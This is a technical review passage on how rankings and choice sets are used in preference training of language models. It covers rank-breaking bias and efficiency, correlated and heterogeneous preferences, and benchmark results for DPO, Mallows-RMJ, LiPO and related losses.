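A developer who has collected rankings can keep only the best and worst responses in each choice set as a training pair, split each ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a separate comparison (*rank breaking*), or train on the full likelihood of the ranking. If people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, one can calculate how much information each method loses.

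### Keeping the best and the worst

In the running example, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.315 and the reverse ranking has probability 0.070. These are the only two rankings with A and C at opposite ends, so among best-worst pairs of A and C, A wins with odds of 4.48 to 1, which is $e^{1.5}$. DPO therefore fits a margin of 1.5, although the true gap is 1.

The general formula for three responses shows where the extra 0.5 comes from:

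$$\frac{P(A,B,C)}{P(C,B,A)}=e^{r_A-r_C}\times\frac{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}.$$

The first factor is the Bradley-Terry odds. The second appears because C beats A in a record only if A also finishes below B, which A does less often than C does. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy would raise the odds of A against C by a factor of 20 instead of 7.4.

The selected data do not reveal this bias. The same calculation gives A a lead of 0.84 over B and B a lead of 0.66 over C, which add up to exactly 1.5, A's lead over C. A Bradley-Terry model therefore fits the best-worst pairs perfectly, and the data would pass the triangle test of Wills and colleagues. The bias exaggerates the gaps between responses but does not reverse them. It grows with the size of the choice set. For example, if one response has a reward of 1 and four others have 0, the best-worst margin between it and any of the others is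 2.43.

These figures apply to judges whose rankings vary as Plackett-Luce assumes. If a scoring model always returns the same ranking, the best response wins every comparison, and the margin that minimises DPO's loss is infinite even with pairs.

### Which pairs are safe to keep?

Breaking a complete ranking into all its pairs does not cause this bias, because under Plackett-Luce each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model. Other ways of selecting pairs can widen or narrow the gaps. The table shows the log-odds each selection would produce in the running example with unlimited data.

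| Comparisons kept from each ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best against each of the others | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Neighbours in the ranking | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Each of the others against the worst | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| Best against worst | 0.84 | 0.66 | 1.50 |

An estimate is *consistent* if it approaches the truth as the data grow. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves which ways of breaking complete rankings into pairs give consistent estimates under Plackett-Luce. They must compare the response at a given place in the ranking with every response below it, and give those comparisons equal weight. They can use one place or several, and different places may have different weights. This works because each place is a multinomial logit choice from the remaining responses, and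 IIA preserves the odds between the possible winners. Keeping only some of the comparisons for a place can distort those odds.

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) describes a common practice of taking every pair that a partial ranking implies and weighting them all equally. It reports that this can leave an error that persists however large the sample. Someone who approves of two responses out of three, without ordering them, has in effect only named the worst. Training on the liked-versus-other pairs then gives A a lead of 1.26 over C. The consistent alternative, based on a result by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, finds each response that divides the others into those known to be better and those known to be worse, and compares it only with the worse ones. The record "C is worst" yields no such comparisons, so only the full likelihood can use it. A top-$k$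 ranking avoids the problem because each listed response beats everything below it.

### How much is a ranking worth?

A consistent method can still waste data. Pairs from the same ranking overlap, and rank breaking ignores the overlap. In the running example with n rankings, the variance of the estimated gap between A and C is 4.2/n when training on all pairs and 4.0/n with the full likelihood, so rank breaking needs about 4% more rankings for the same precision. Rank breaking also understates the variance of its own estimate, because treating the pairs as independent gives 3.2/n instead of 4.2/n.

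For $K$ equally good responses, the share of the information that rank breaking retains has an exact formula:

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)(K-H_K)},\qquad H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K.$$

This is 96% for three responses, 92% for five and 87% for ten, and never falls below 75%. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove that full, marginal and quasi-likelihood estimates are all consistent as the number of items grows, provided the comparisons link the items well enough. They describe the choice among the three estimates as a trade-off between precision and computation, though for language models the loss of precision looks small.

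By the same calculation, picking the best of $K$ equally good responses gives as much information about their rewards as $2(K-1)/K$ comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. That is 1.3 comparisons for three responses and 1.8 for ten, and always less than 2. A full ranking is a series of such choices, which together give as much information as $2(K-H_K)$ comparisons, where $H_K$ is the $K$th harmonic number. For ten responses, that is about 14 comparisons, although the ranking orders 45 pairs.

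This agrees with research on *bandits*, problems in which a learner chooses what to test next. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) considers a learner who wants an item within $\varepsilon$ of the best of $n$, with failure probability at most $\delta$. If each test reveals only the winner of a set, the learner needs on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ tests, whatever the size of the set. For ranking all the items, *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) also finds no benefit from larger sets when people name only the winner, but learning is $m$ times as fast when they rank their top $m$. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) reports the same pattern for *regret*, the total loss from poor choices made while learning. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) uses rank breaking to find the best item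 under a much wider class of random-utility models than Plackett-Luce, and concludes that IIA is not essential for an optimal rate.

Larger choice sets also take longer to read. Someone who picks the best of ten responses reads all ten but supplies only as much information as 1.8 pairwise comparisons, which would require reading fewer than four. If the same person ranks all ten, the equivalent comparisons would require reading about 28. Larger sets are therefore worth the reading time mainly when people rank them, although judges who pick only a winner still avoid reading a new prompt for each comparison.

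### Regret and the size of the choice set

The bandit results treat every item separately, but language models have to generalise across prompts. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) study a simple version of that problem in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, and the unknown weight vector has length at most $B$. In each of $T$ rounds, the algorithm receives a random prompt, picks a choice set $S_t$ of at most $K$ responses, and observes a ranking of them drawn from a Plackett-Luce model. After the last round, it picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. Its *suboptimality gap*, a form of regret, is the average reward lost relative to always picking the best response.

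With high probability, the gap is at most of the order

$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}}\;+\;\frac{d^2K^4e^{6B}}{T},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. If every choice set has $K$ responses, the first term is $d/\sqrt{KT}$, so moving from pairs to sets of eight halves it. Training on all pairs gives the same first term and removes $K^4$ from the second.

The earlier paper *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses fixed datasets of rankings. Lee and colleagues summarise its bound as being of the order $e^BK^2\sqrt{d/T}$, which increases with $K$. This growth seems to come from the analysis and doesn't show that longer rankings do harm, since an upper bound can be loose. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a gap below the order of $d/(K\sqrt T)$. Their own upper bound is larger than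 this by a factor of $\sqrt K$, so the exact benefit of larger sets is still open.

Their result depends on choosing the sets well. The algorithm starts with the pair whose comparison would be most informative and adds a response only if the set's average uncertainty doesn't fall. The second term is also slow to become negligible. If we ignore the hidden constants, it exceeds the first term until about 20 million rounds with $d=5$, $B=1$ and $K=5$, even for the version that uses all pairs.

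In simulations with those values of $d$ and $B$, larger sets helped within 200 rounds, far sooner than the bound can explain. With $K=5$, the final gap was 0.04 using the full likelihood and 0.02 using all pairs, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for randomly chosen sets. Lee and colleagues say the full-likelihood version did worse because it had to approximate an average over rankings when choosing each set. Larger sets also helped on 5,000 prompts from each of two real datasets, although a reward model supplied the rankings and the algorithm chose among existing responses instead of training a language model to write new ones.

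### What pairs cannot reveal

So far, larger sets have only saved data. If people's utilities are correlated, they also contain information that no number of pairs can supply.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the *correlated probit*, a random-utility model in which the utilities of all the responses follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A positive covariance between two responses means that people who like one tend to like the other. If all the means are zero, every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the covariances are, so pairwise data cannot reveal them, but choices from three responses do depend on them. If A, B and C have independent utilities with equal variances, each gets a third of the choices. If A and B are instead near-copies, with a correlation of 0.9, C gets 45% and the other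 two get 27.5% each, which is the red bus and blue bus pattern.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any means and any covariance matrix over three or more responses, infinitely many other combinations give the same pairwise probabilities. Best-of-three choices remove the ambiguity, apart from changes that never affect a choice, such as adding the same random amount to every utility. The proof has three steps:

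1. Recover the probability of each ranking. The share of people who rank $i$ above $j$ above $k$ is the share who prefer $j$ to $k$, minus the share who pick $j$ from all three.
2. Picture the utilities of three responses, after subtracting their average, as a point in a plane. Each of the six rankings corresponds to one slice of the plane, and only one normal distribution, up to scale, puts the right probability in every slice.
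3. Use pairs that appear in several triples to put all the triples on a common scale.

With $n$ responses, their algorithm estimates every mean and covariance to within $\varepsilon$ from on the order of $n^2\varepsilon^{-2}\gamma^{-24}$ ranked triples, up to logarithmic factors, where every ranking of every triple has probability at least $\gamma$. They also prove that the factor $n^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ is unavoidable. The factor $\gamma^{-24}$ makes the guarantee useless for planning. A triple has six possible rankings, so $\gamma$ is at most one sixth and $\gamma^{-24}$ is at least $4.7\times10^{18}$. Even $n^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ triples are a lot to collect for language models, because every prompt brings new responses, so a practical model would have to infer correlations from the text.

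The experiments tested whether knowing how a person ranked four items helps predict their choice between two others. The table gives median accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, zero means, covariances of ±1 | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| Simulated, random means and covariances | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Sushi, complete rankings | 66 | 65 | 68 |
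| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| MovieLens, most-rated films | 59 | 55 | 59 |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61 | 56 | 61 |

Three-way choices clearly improve the probit, but on the real data it mostly only matches the logit, which leaves out correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in average popularity. Correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit selected two types of tuna, which appeal to the same people. The probit trained on three-way choices replaced one of them with sea urchin, so more people found their favourite on the menu. The analogous case for a language model is an interface that offers several answers at once.

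### Opposing groups of judges

Pairwise choices can also fail to reveal hidden groups with different preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the weights vary between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, each option in every pair is chosen half the time, just as it would be if nobody had a preference.

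Uneven groups are no easier to detect. Suppose 60% of people have the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, and 40% have −1, −0.5 and 0. Together they choose A over C 54.6% of the time. A population in which 20% have the first set of rewards and 80% are indifferent would have the same choice rates for this pair and the others. The first population has a conflict to resolve, whereas the minority in the second can be pleased without making anyone worse off. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this kind of ambiguity, namely whether disagreement in pairwise data reflects lasting differences between people, answers that a forced choice conceals, or both.

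*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that the ambiguity also breaks DPO's derivation, because the best policy depends on the average reward. Procaccia and colleagues showed that anonymous comparisons do not determine this average.

With three responses, the populations in the example choose B at different rates, 30.7% if the groups are opposed and 32.8% if most people are indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that one choice from three responses per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. The result requires infinitely many people, a distribution without extremely heavy tails, and features that vary freely around zero. People's weights must also be unrelated to the responses they see. Pairs can also work if the dataset records who made each choice, but each person must then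 make at least as many varied comparisons as there are features.

Even if the distribution can be recovered in theory, doing so may take a great many judges. Telling the two populations apart from this choice set alone, with an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level, would take about 4,000 judges. If tastes were five times as strong, B's share would be 7.5% in one population and 28% in the other, and a few dozen judges would be enough.

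To use such data, Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO. It works like Feng and Tang's clustering of sushi preferences, but each cluster has its own copy of the policy instead of a central ranking. They tested it on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the best-matching policy ranked as each personality would.

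| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, three responses | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with known groups | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Three-way choices improved results with the opposing groups, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the results with known groups remained. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in each record.

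Collecting larger choice sets does not help with hidden groups unless the model can represent those groups. If the opposing groups in the example are equal in size, A and C each get 34.6% of the choices and B gets 30.7%. Training with an ordinary multinomial logit loss gives B a reward 0.12 below the others and does not capture the conflict. Rank breaking discards the evidence of conflict before training begins, because each pair taken alone splits evenly.

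### Responses that nobody sees

Every choice set leaves out almost all the responses the policy could write. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the DPO loss cannot have a unique minimiser if even one response never appears in the data. Zeng and colleagues' toy case involved a response that the reference policy never writes, but the problem also arises when the reference policy can write every response.

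If the reference policy gives responses A, B and C a probability of 5% each and $\beta$ is 0.5, a policy with implicit rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 gives them 37%, 14% and 5%, which leaves 44% for all other responses. Dividing those three probabilities by ten and giving the remainder to other responses lowers each of the three implicit rewards by 1.15. The margins and the loss stay the same, but responses that nobody has judged now have a total probability of 94%. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) shows that such solutions can make the judged responses arbitrarily improbable. It also proves that the RLHF optimum is the only solution when the data cover every response and preferences follow Bradley-Terry.

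If a dataset compares A only with B and C only with D, the gap between A and C is arbitrary because nothing connects the two pairs. A single choice set containing all four responses fixes this by connecting them.

Hong and colleagues use the largest possible choice set. Their model is a multinomial logit over every response that could exist, which makes the rewards unique up to a constant. Nobody can compute its denominator, so their training loss, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), approximates it with the best-of-set loss and extra rejected responses taken from other prompts. These responses require no extra data collection, and a person would almost never prefer an answer to a different question. DPO does not seem to learn this preference well, since in a preliminary experiment it gave such mismatched answers implicit rewards not much lower than those of ordinary rejected responses.

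On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with four responses per prompt, adding two mismatched answers to the best-of-set loss raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 17.3% to 22.0%. Scores on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, hardly differed, at 7.50 and 7.58 out of 10. The theory guarantees the right answer only as the number of rejected responses grows without limit. With only a few, the loss still has many minimisers. The reference policy would almost never write the added answers for that prompt, so making them less likely does little to restrict the plausible responses that nobody has judged. The improvement therefore probably comes from how the network generalises.

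## Do these losses produce better models?

The main evidence on the multinomial logit and Mallows-RMJ losses comes from experiments by Tang and Feng in their RCPO paper (ICLR 2026). They trained three open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Each model wrote five responses per prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored and ranked them.

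The methods used different parts of these rankings. DPO, SimPO and pairwise Mallows-RMJ trained on the best and worst responses. The best-of-set losses used all five responses but only the winner's rank, and the top-2 losses also used the runner-up's rank. Another DPO run used the seven pairs that a top-2 ranking implies, since the winner beats four responses and the runner-up beats three.

### Results for Llama

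GPT-4.1-mini compared each trained model's answers with fixed reference answers on three sets of prompts. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo, and Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems with reference answers from an older GPT-4. The third set has 1,961 held-out UltraFeedback prompts, with the dataset's preferred responses as reference answers. AlpacaEval 2 gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. The table shows win rates in per cent.

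| Training of Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.76 | 24.40 | 23.6 | 42.51 |
| DPO, best and worst | 41.24 | 40.24 | 32.6 | 62.36 |
| DPO, seven pairs | 33.02 | 38.47 | 29.6 | 51.95 |
| SimPO | 44.15 | 38.84 | 33.5 | 50.17 |
| Multinomial logit, best of five | 41.33 | 48.08 | 35.6 | 64.64 |
| Multinomial logit, top 2 | 40.12 | 47.69 | 35.8 | 64.01 |
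| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 | 66.28 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 | 67.56 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 | 68.91 |

Top-2 Mallows-RMJ came first on three of the four measures, beating DPO by 12.8 points on raw AlpacaEval, 4.6 on Arena-Hard and 6.6 on UltraFeedback. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, it led DPO by only 0.7 points, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, and trailed SimPO by 2.2. The 19.5-point gain on raw AlpacaEval that Tang and Feng highlight is over IPO. They leave DPO and SimPO out of that comparison because they count both as members of their own framework.

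Length explains much of the raw lead. The untrained model and DPO score nearly the same with and without length control. Length control raises SimPO's score by 5 points but lowers top-2 Mallows-RMJ's by 11, which indicates that top-2 Mallows-RMJ's answers were much longer than the reference answers. AI judges tend to favour length for its own sake, although a longer answer may also deserve to win because it explains more. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AlpacaEval introduced the length-controlled rate to reduce this bias. Tang and Feng's Arena-Hard and UltraFeedback scores are not corrected for length, so some of the lead there may also come from length.

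Pairwise Mallows-RMJ and DPO were trained on the same pairs, so comparing them isolates the effect of the loss. Switching from DPO to pairwise Mallows-RMJ raised the raw AlpacaEval score by 8.5 points, two thirds of the total gain. The rest of that gain came from training on all five responses and using the runner-up's rank. The switch also raised the Arena-Hard and UltraFeedback scores by 3.9 points each, but lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 1.9 points.

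Even this comparison changes two things, since Mallows-RMJ adds a dispersion weight for each prompt as well as the sigmoid. Tang and Feng's further tests vary several settings but not this weight. The sigmoid alone may explain the lead over DPO, because a loss with the sigmoid but no weight had a similar lead in Nishimori and colleagues' tests on unaltered UltraFeedback labels.

The multinomial logit's loss on two responses is DPO's loss, so its gain over DPO comes from the larger choice set. Training on the best of five responses raised the raw score by 7.8 points and the length-controlled score by 0.1. The top-2 version, which adds the runner-up, scored slightly lower on every measure except Arena-Hard.

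### Other models and another judge

For Gemma and Mistral, Tang and Feng compared only top-2 Mallows-RMJ with DPO and SimPO.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, DPO | 58.01 | 56.13 | 59.9 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 54.11 | 47.23 | 57.4 |
| Gemma, Mallows-RMJ top 2 | 55.64 | 59.82 | 60.9 |
| Mistral, DPO | 23.32 | 19.91 | 16.8 |
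| Mistral, SimPO | 26.32 | 30.13 | 19.3 |
| Mistral, Mallows-RMJ top 2 | 29.57 | 37.58 | 16.9 |

The paper's claim that Mallows-RMJ is consistently better than its competitors is too strong. Mallows-RMJ had the highest raw AlpacaEval score on both Gemma and Mistral, but DPO had the highest length-controlled score on Gemma, and SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score on Mistral. The strongest evidence for Mallows-RMJ is its length-controlled AlpacaEval score on Mistral, which was 6.3 points higher than DPO's and 3.3 points higher than SimPO's.

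The Arena-Hard results also depend on which model judges. Tang and Feng repeated the test for Llama with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The next table gives win rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Judge: GPT-4.1-mini | Judge: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.6 (30.6–34.7) | 25.9 (24.7–27.3) |
| SimPO | 33.5 (31.3–35.8) | 27.2 (25.4–28.7) |
| Multinomial logit, best of five | 35.6 (33.6–37.4) | 25.1 (23.1–27.0) |
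| Multinomial logit, top 2 | 35.8 (33.2–38.2) | 24.9 (23.6–26.5) |
| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst | 36.5 (34.3–38.6) | 27.4 (25.8–28.9) |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 36.3 (34.6–37.9) | 25.4 (23.8–27.3) |
| Mallows-RMJ, top 2 | 37.2 (35.0–39.4) | 25.8 (24.1–27.5) |

With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the intervals for DPO and top-2 Mallows-RMJ did not overlap. With GPT-5-mini, top-2 Mallows-RMJ's 4.6-point lead over DPO disappeared, and all seven intervals overlapped between 25.8 and 26.5. Every method trained on five responses scored slightly below DPO, so larger choice sets showed no benefit under this judge. Pairwise Mallows-RMJ scored highest, but its 1.5-point lead over DPO could be due to chance. On Gemma, top-2 Mallows-RMJ still led DPO with GPT-5-mini as judge, by 51.0% to 49.4%, but the intervals again overlapped.

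GPT-5-mini may favour long answers less than the other judge does. If so, the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval results would have the same explanation, but testing this would require comparing answers of similar length with both judges.

### How many responses, and how much of the ranking?

Tang and Feng also varied the size of the choice set and the number of ranked places for the Mallows-RMJ loss on Llama, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

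| Responses in the set | Places recorded | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.33 | 48.71 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 40.28 | 50.49 | 36.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 39.57 | 49.65 | 36.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 39.19 | 51.17 | 36.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 41.95 | 53.01 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 41.05 | 52.59 | 37.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 39.92 | 51.08 | 37.4 |

They conclude that ranking the top two of five responses works best, and that longer rankings may add noise because the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge. The differences are too small to establish this. With five responses, the raw scores differ by less than 2 points, and each has a standard error of about 1.7. On Arena-Hard, ranking the top three did best, but the intervals all overlap. Only the length-controlled scores differ by clearly more than their standard errors, which are about 0.3. These errors look low, since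 *MallowsPO* reports errors of about 0.8 for the same measure. The benefit of larger sets is also uncertain. When only the winner was recorded, going from two responses to five raised the raw score by 2.5 points but hardly changed the other two scores.

Training time depended on the number of responses, not on the choice model or the length of the ranking. On a server with seven H100 processors, training took 1.5 hours with pairs, about 2.3 hours with sets of three and 3.5 hours with sets of five.

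Top-2 Mallows-RMJ roughly matched fully trained DPO after using about 40% of the data, but it needed about the same amount of computation. It trains on five responses per prompt and DPO on two, so 40% of the prompts supply as many responses as DPO's full set. Training on them would take about 1.4 hours, compared with 1.5 for DPO. Using fewer prompts is valuable where prompts are scarce or a person has to read each one.

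### Rankings without human disagreement

A reward model with fixed scores ranks the same five responses the same way every time, even if people would rank them differently. Rankings from such a model therefore contain none of the variation between judges, or between one person's repeated choices, that the multinomial logit and Mallows models describe.

The only errors that could test Mallows-RMJ's robustness were therefore the reward model's systematic ones. The results show how well each loss transfers a reward model's ordering to a policy, as judged by another language model, but not which choice model describes people better.

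The experiments also could not reveal the problem with near-copies, because a reward model scores each response separately and gives a copy of a good response a high score too. Both models might perform worse if trained the same way on human choices.

### MallowsPO

Chen and colleagues tested their pairwise Mallows losses on a wider range of tasks, including one with human labels. The theta version is DPO with a dispersion factor, and the phi version is based on Kendall's tau.

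The first experiment trained policies on 16 pairwise comparisons from a bandit problem with five options and random rewards. The phi version earned a higher average reward than DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. When $\beta$ was small, it also kept some probability on several good options, while DPO put nearly all of it on one.

The 16 comparisons show why spreading the probability helped. The first option won five of its six comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the data ranks it top. Its true average reward is 15.5, but two other options average 16.5. A policy that commits to the apparent winner therefore does worse than one that spreads its probability. This is a danger when there is little data. However, the experiment used only one set of comparisons, and another set might have put one of the better options first.

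Next, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone. The theta version performed about as well as DPO, as expected when the estimated dispersion hardly varies between prompts. The phi version produced equally positive reviews with a smaller KL divergence.

The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's human preference data. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare their answers with those of a DPO model. Two of the three test sets came from sources outside the training data. The table shows each Mallows version's win rate against DPO, in per cent, with a tie counted as half a win.

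| Test prompts | Theta, $\beta=0.1$ | Theta, $\beta=0.5$ | Phi, $\beta=0.1$ | Phi, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.7 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Stack Exchange | 54.4 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 53.3 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 56.7 |

All twelve figures are above 50%, but most of the leads are modest. Before rounding, the Anthropic and Stanford figures are all multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that each comes from at most about 300 comparisons and has a standard error of around 3 points. Several of the leads, taken alone, could therefore be chance. The four columns also share test prompts, so their results are not independent. When the reward model ArmoRM judged instead of GPT-4, the theta version won an average of about 70% of the comparisons on Anthropic's prompts over five runs.

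Finally, Chen and colleagues added the dispersion factor to three methods for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As in RCPO, the model generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model, here ArmoRM, picked the best and worst. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Method | Length-controlled, without factor | Length-controlled, with factor | Raw, without factor | Raw, with factor |
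|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.55 | 43.10 | 42.02 | 43.02 |
| IPO | 43.38 | 44.73 | 43.52 | 44.87 |
| SimPO | 50.04 | 51.89 | 42.11 | 43.76 |

The length-controlled gains are between 0.6 and 1.9 points. They are about as large as the raw gains, unlike those from Mallows-RMJ, so longer answers do not seem to explain them. Each length-controlled score has a standard error of about 0.8, so any single gain is uncertain. For DPO, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten random seeds, and the version with the factor scored higher on average and varied less.

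They also compared DPO with the theta version at six combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate, and the theta version had the higher win rate in five. But results varied far more between settings than between the two methods. At $\beta=0.01$, doubling the learning rate cut DPO's length-controlled score from 42.6% to 27.4%, while the largest gain from the dispersion factor was 2.2 points. Unequal tuning could therefore easily produce a difference as large as those between most of these losses, which is a reason for caution about any table in which one team trains both its own method and several competitors.

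### Plackett-Luce and losses that are not likelihoods

Search engines have long faced a similar problem in learning to order documents from examples of good rankings. Researchers in that field, called *learning to rank*, often optimise a measure of ranking quality instead of a likelihood. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compared both approaches for language models.

They sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter T5 model trained on Reddit summaries or Anthropic dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter model then compared every pair, and each response's label $\psi$ was its average probability of winning. The preferred method, LiPO-λ, uses DPO's loss on every pair but multiplies it by a weight:

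$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\;\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the place of response $i$ when the policy's implicit rewards order the responses. A pair gets a large weight if the labels differ greatly and if swapping the two responses would change the top of the ranking.

Suppose responses A, B and C have labels of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the policy ranks them in that order. The weights are 0.31 for A over B, 0.08 for B over C and 0.72 for A over C. The loss therefore puts much more weight on placing the best response correctly than on ordering the other two. Because the weights depend on the policy's current ranking and on the sizes of the labels, the loss is not the negative logarithm of any choice probability.

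The next table shows the percentage of the trained model's answers that PaLM 2 preferred to a reference answer. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 percentage point.

| Loss | Summaries, 770M | Dialogue, 770M | Summaries, 11B | Dialogue, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 | 82.4 | 68.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 | 82.0 | 68.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 | 83.8 | 69.8 |

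Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO trained on all pairs, which agrees with the calculation that rank breaking loses little information (about 12% for eight equally good responses). LiPO-λ scored highest every time, but by only one or two points except with the small model on dialogue.

People also judged the small models. When raters chose the best of three summaries, they picked LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and Plackett-Luce's 16%, with no clear winner in the rest. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%, in the same order. On a five-point quality scale, LiPO-λ's summaries averaged 3.80, while DPO's and Plackett-Luce's averaged 3.63 and 3.67.

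A softmax loss on all eight responses performed badly, scoring 58.6% on summaries and 28.9% on dialogue. It resembles the multinomial logit loss, but this result is weak evidence about training on the best of a set, because the targets differ. The softmax loss trained the policy's shares to match each response's label divided by the sum of all the labels. With eight responses, this target is quite flat. Even a response that always wins has a target share of only about 23%, compared with 100% in the best-of-set loss.

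Liu and colleagues also ran one of the few tests on rankings made by people. They used the English prompts in the OpenAssistant dataset that had exactly three ranked responses, which gave 2,600 training prompts and 155 test prompts. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference answers, DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. The gap between LiPO-λ and DPO is only two or three answers out of 155, so the test is too small to distinguish the methods.

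In *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) trained directly on a smoothed version of NDCG, a search-engine measure that gives most credit for putting good responses near the top. For each prompt they used eight responses from several models, scored by ArmoRM. The table gives win rates for the trained Mistral-7B against the same model before preference training, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

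| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 74.8 | 52.2 |
| DPO, best against each of the others | 86.7 | 63.4 |
| DPO, all pairs | 82.8 | 61.6 |
| LiPO-λ's weighted pairs | 86.1 | 69.1 |
| Plackett-Luce | 83.5 | 66.6 |
| Smoothed NDCG | 87.5 | 67.8 |

Every method that used all eight responses beat DPO trained on only the best and worst responses by at least 8 points on AlpacaEval. The differences among the methods that used all eight were smaller. The MT-Bench figures are imprecise because the benchmark has only 80 questions. On a model with half a billion parameters, smoothed NDCG again had the highest AlpacaEval score, 61.6%, but the other methods scored between 57% and 61%, and using more responses made little difference.

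A closer approximation to NDCG did not produce a better model. Like the exact Mallows-RMJ loss, exact NDCG changes only when two responses swap places, so as the approximation improved, more of the loss had no gradient. The published version, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2025), adds that NDCG-based losses improve the model's ranking accuracy more than Bradley-Terry losses do.

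These results conflict with RCPO's on training with many pairs. In RCPO, DPO with seven pairs per prompt scored 8.2 length-controlled points below DPO with one, whereas in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* using all pairs was clearly better than using one on the 7-billion-parameter model. The way the pairs are used in training may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues combine all the pairs for a prompt into one loss, so extra pairs don't add training steps. Tang and Feng treat each pair as a separate record, and their training time rose from 1.5 to 11.5 hours. If the policy also took about seven times as many steps at the same learning rate, it may have overfitted, and the lower score would then reflect the training schedule more than rank breaking.

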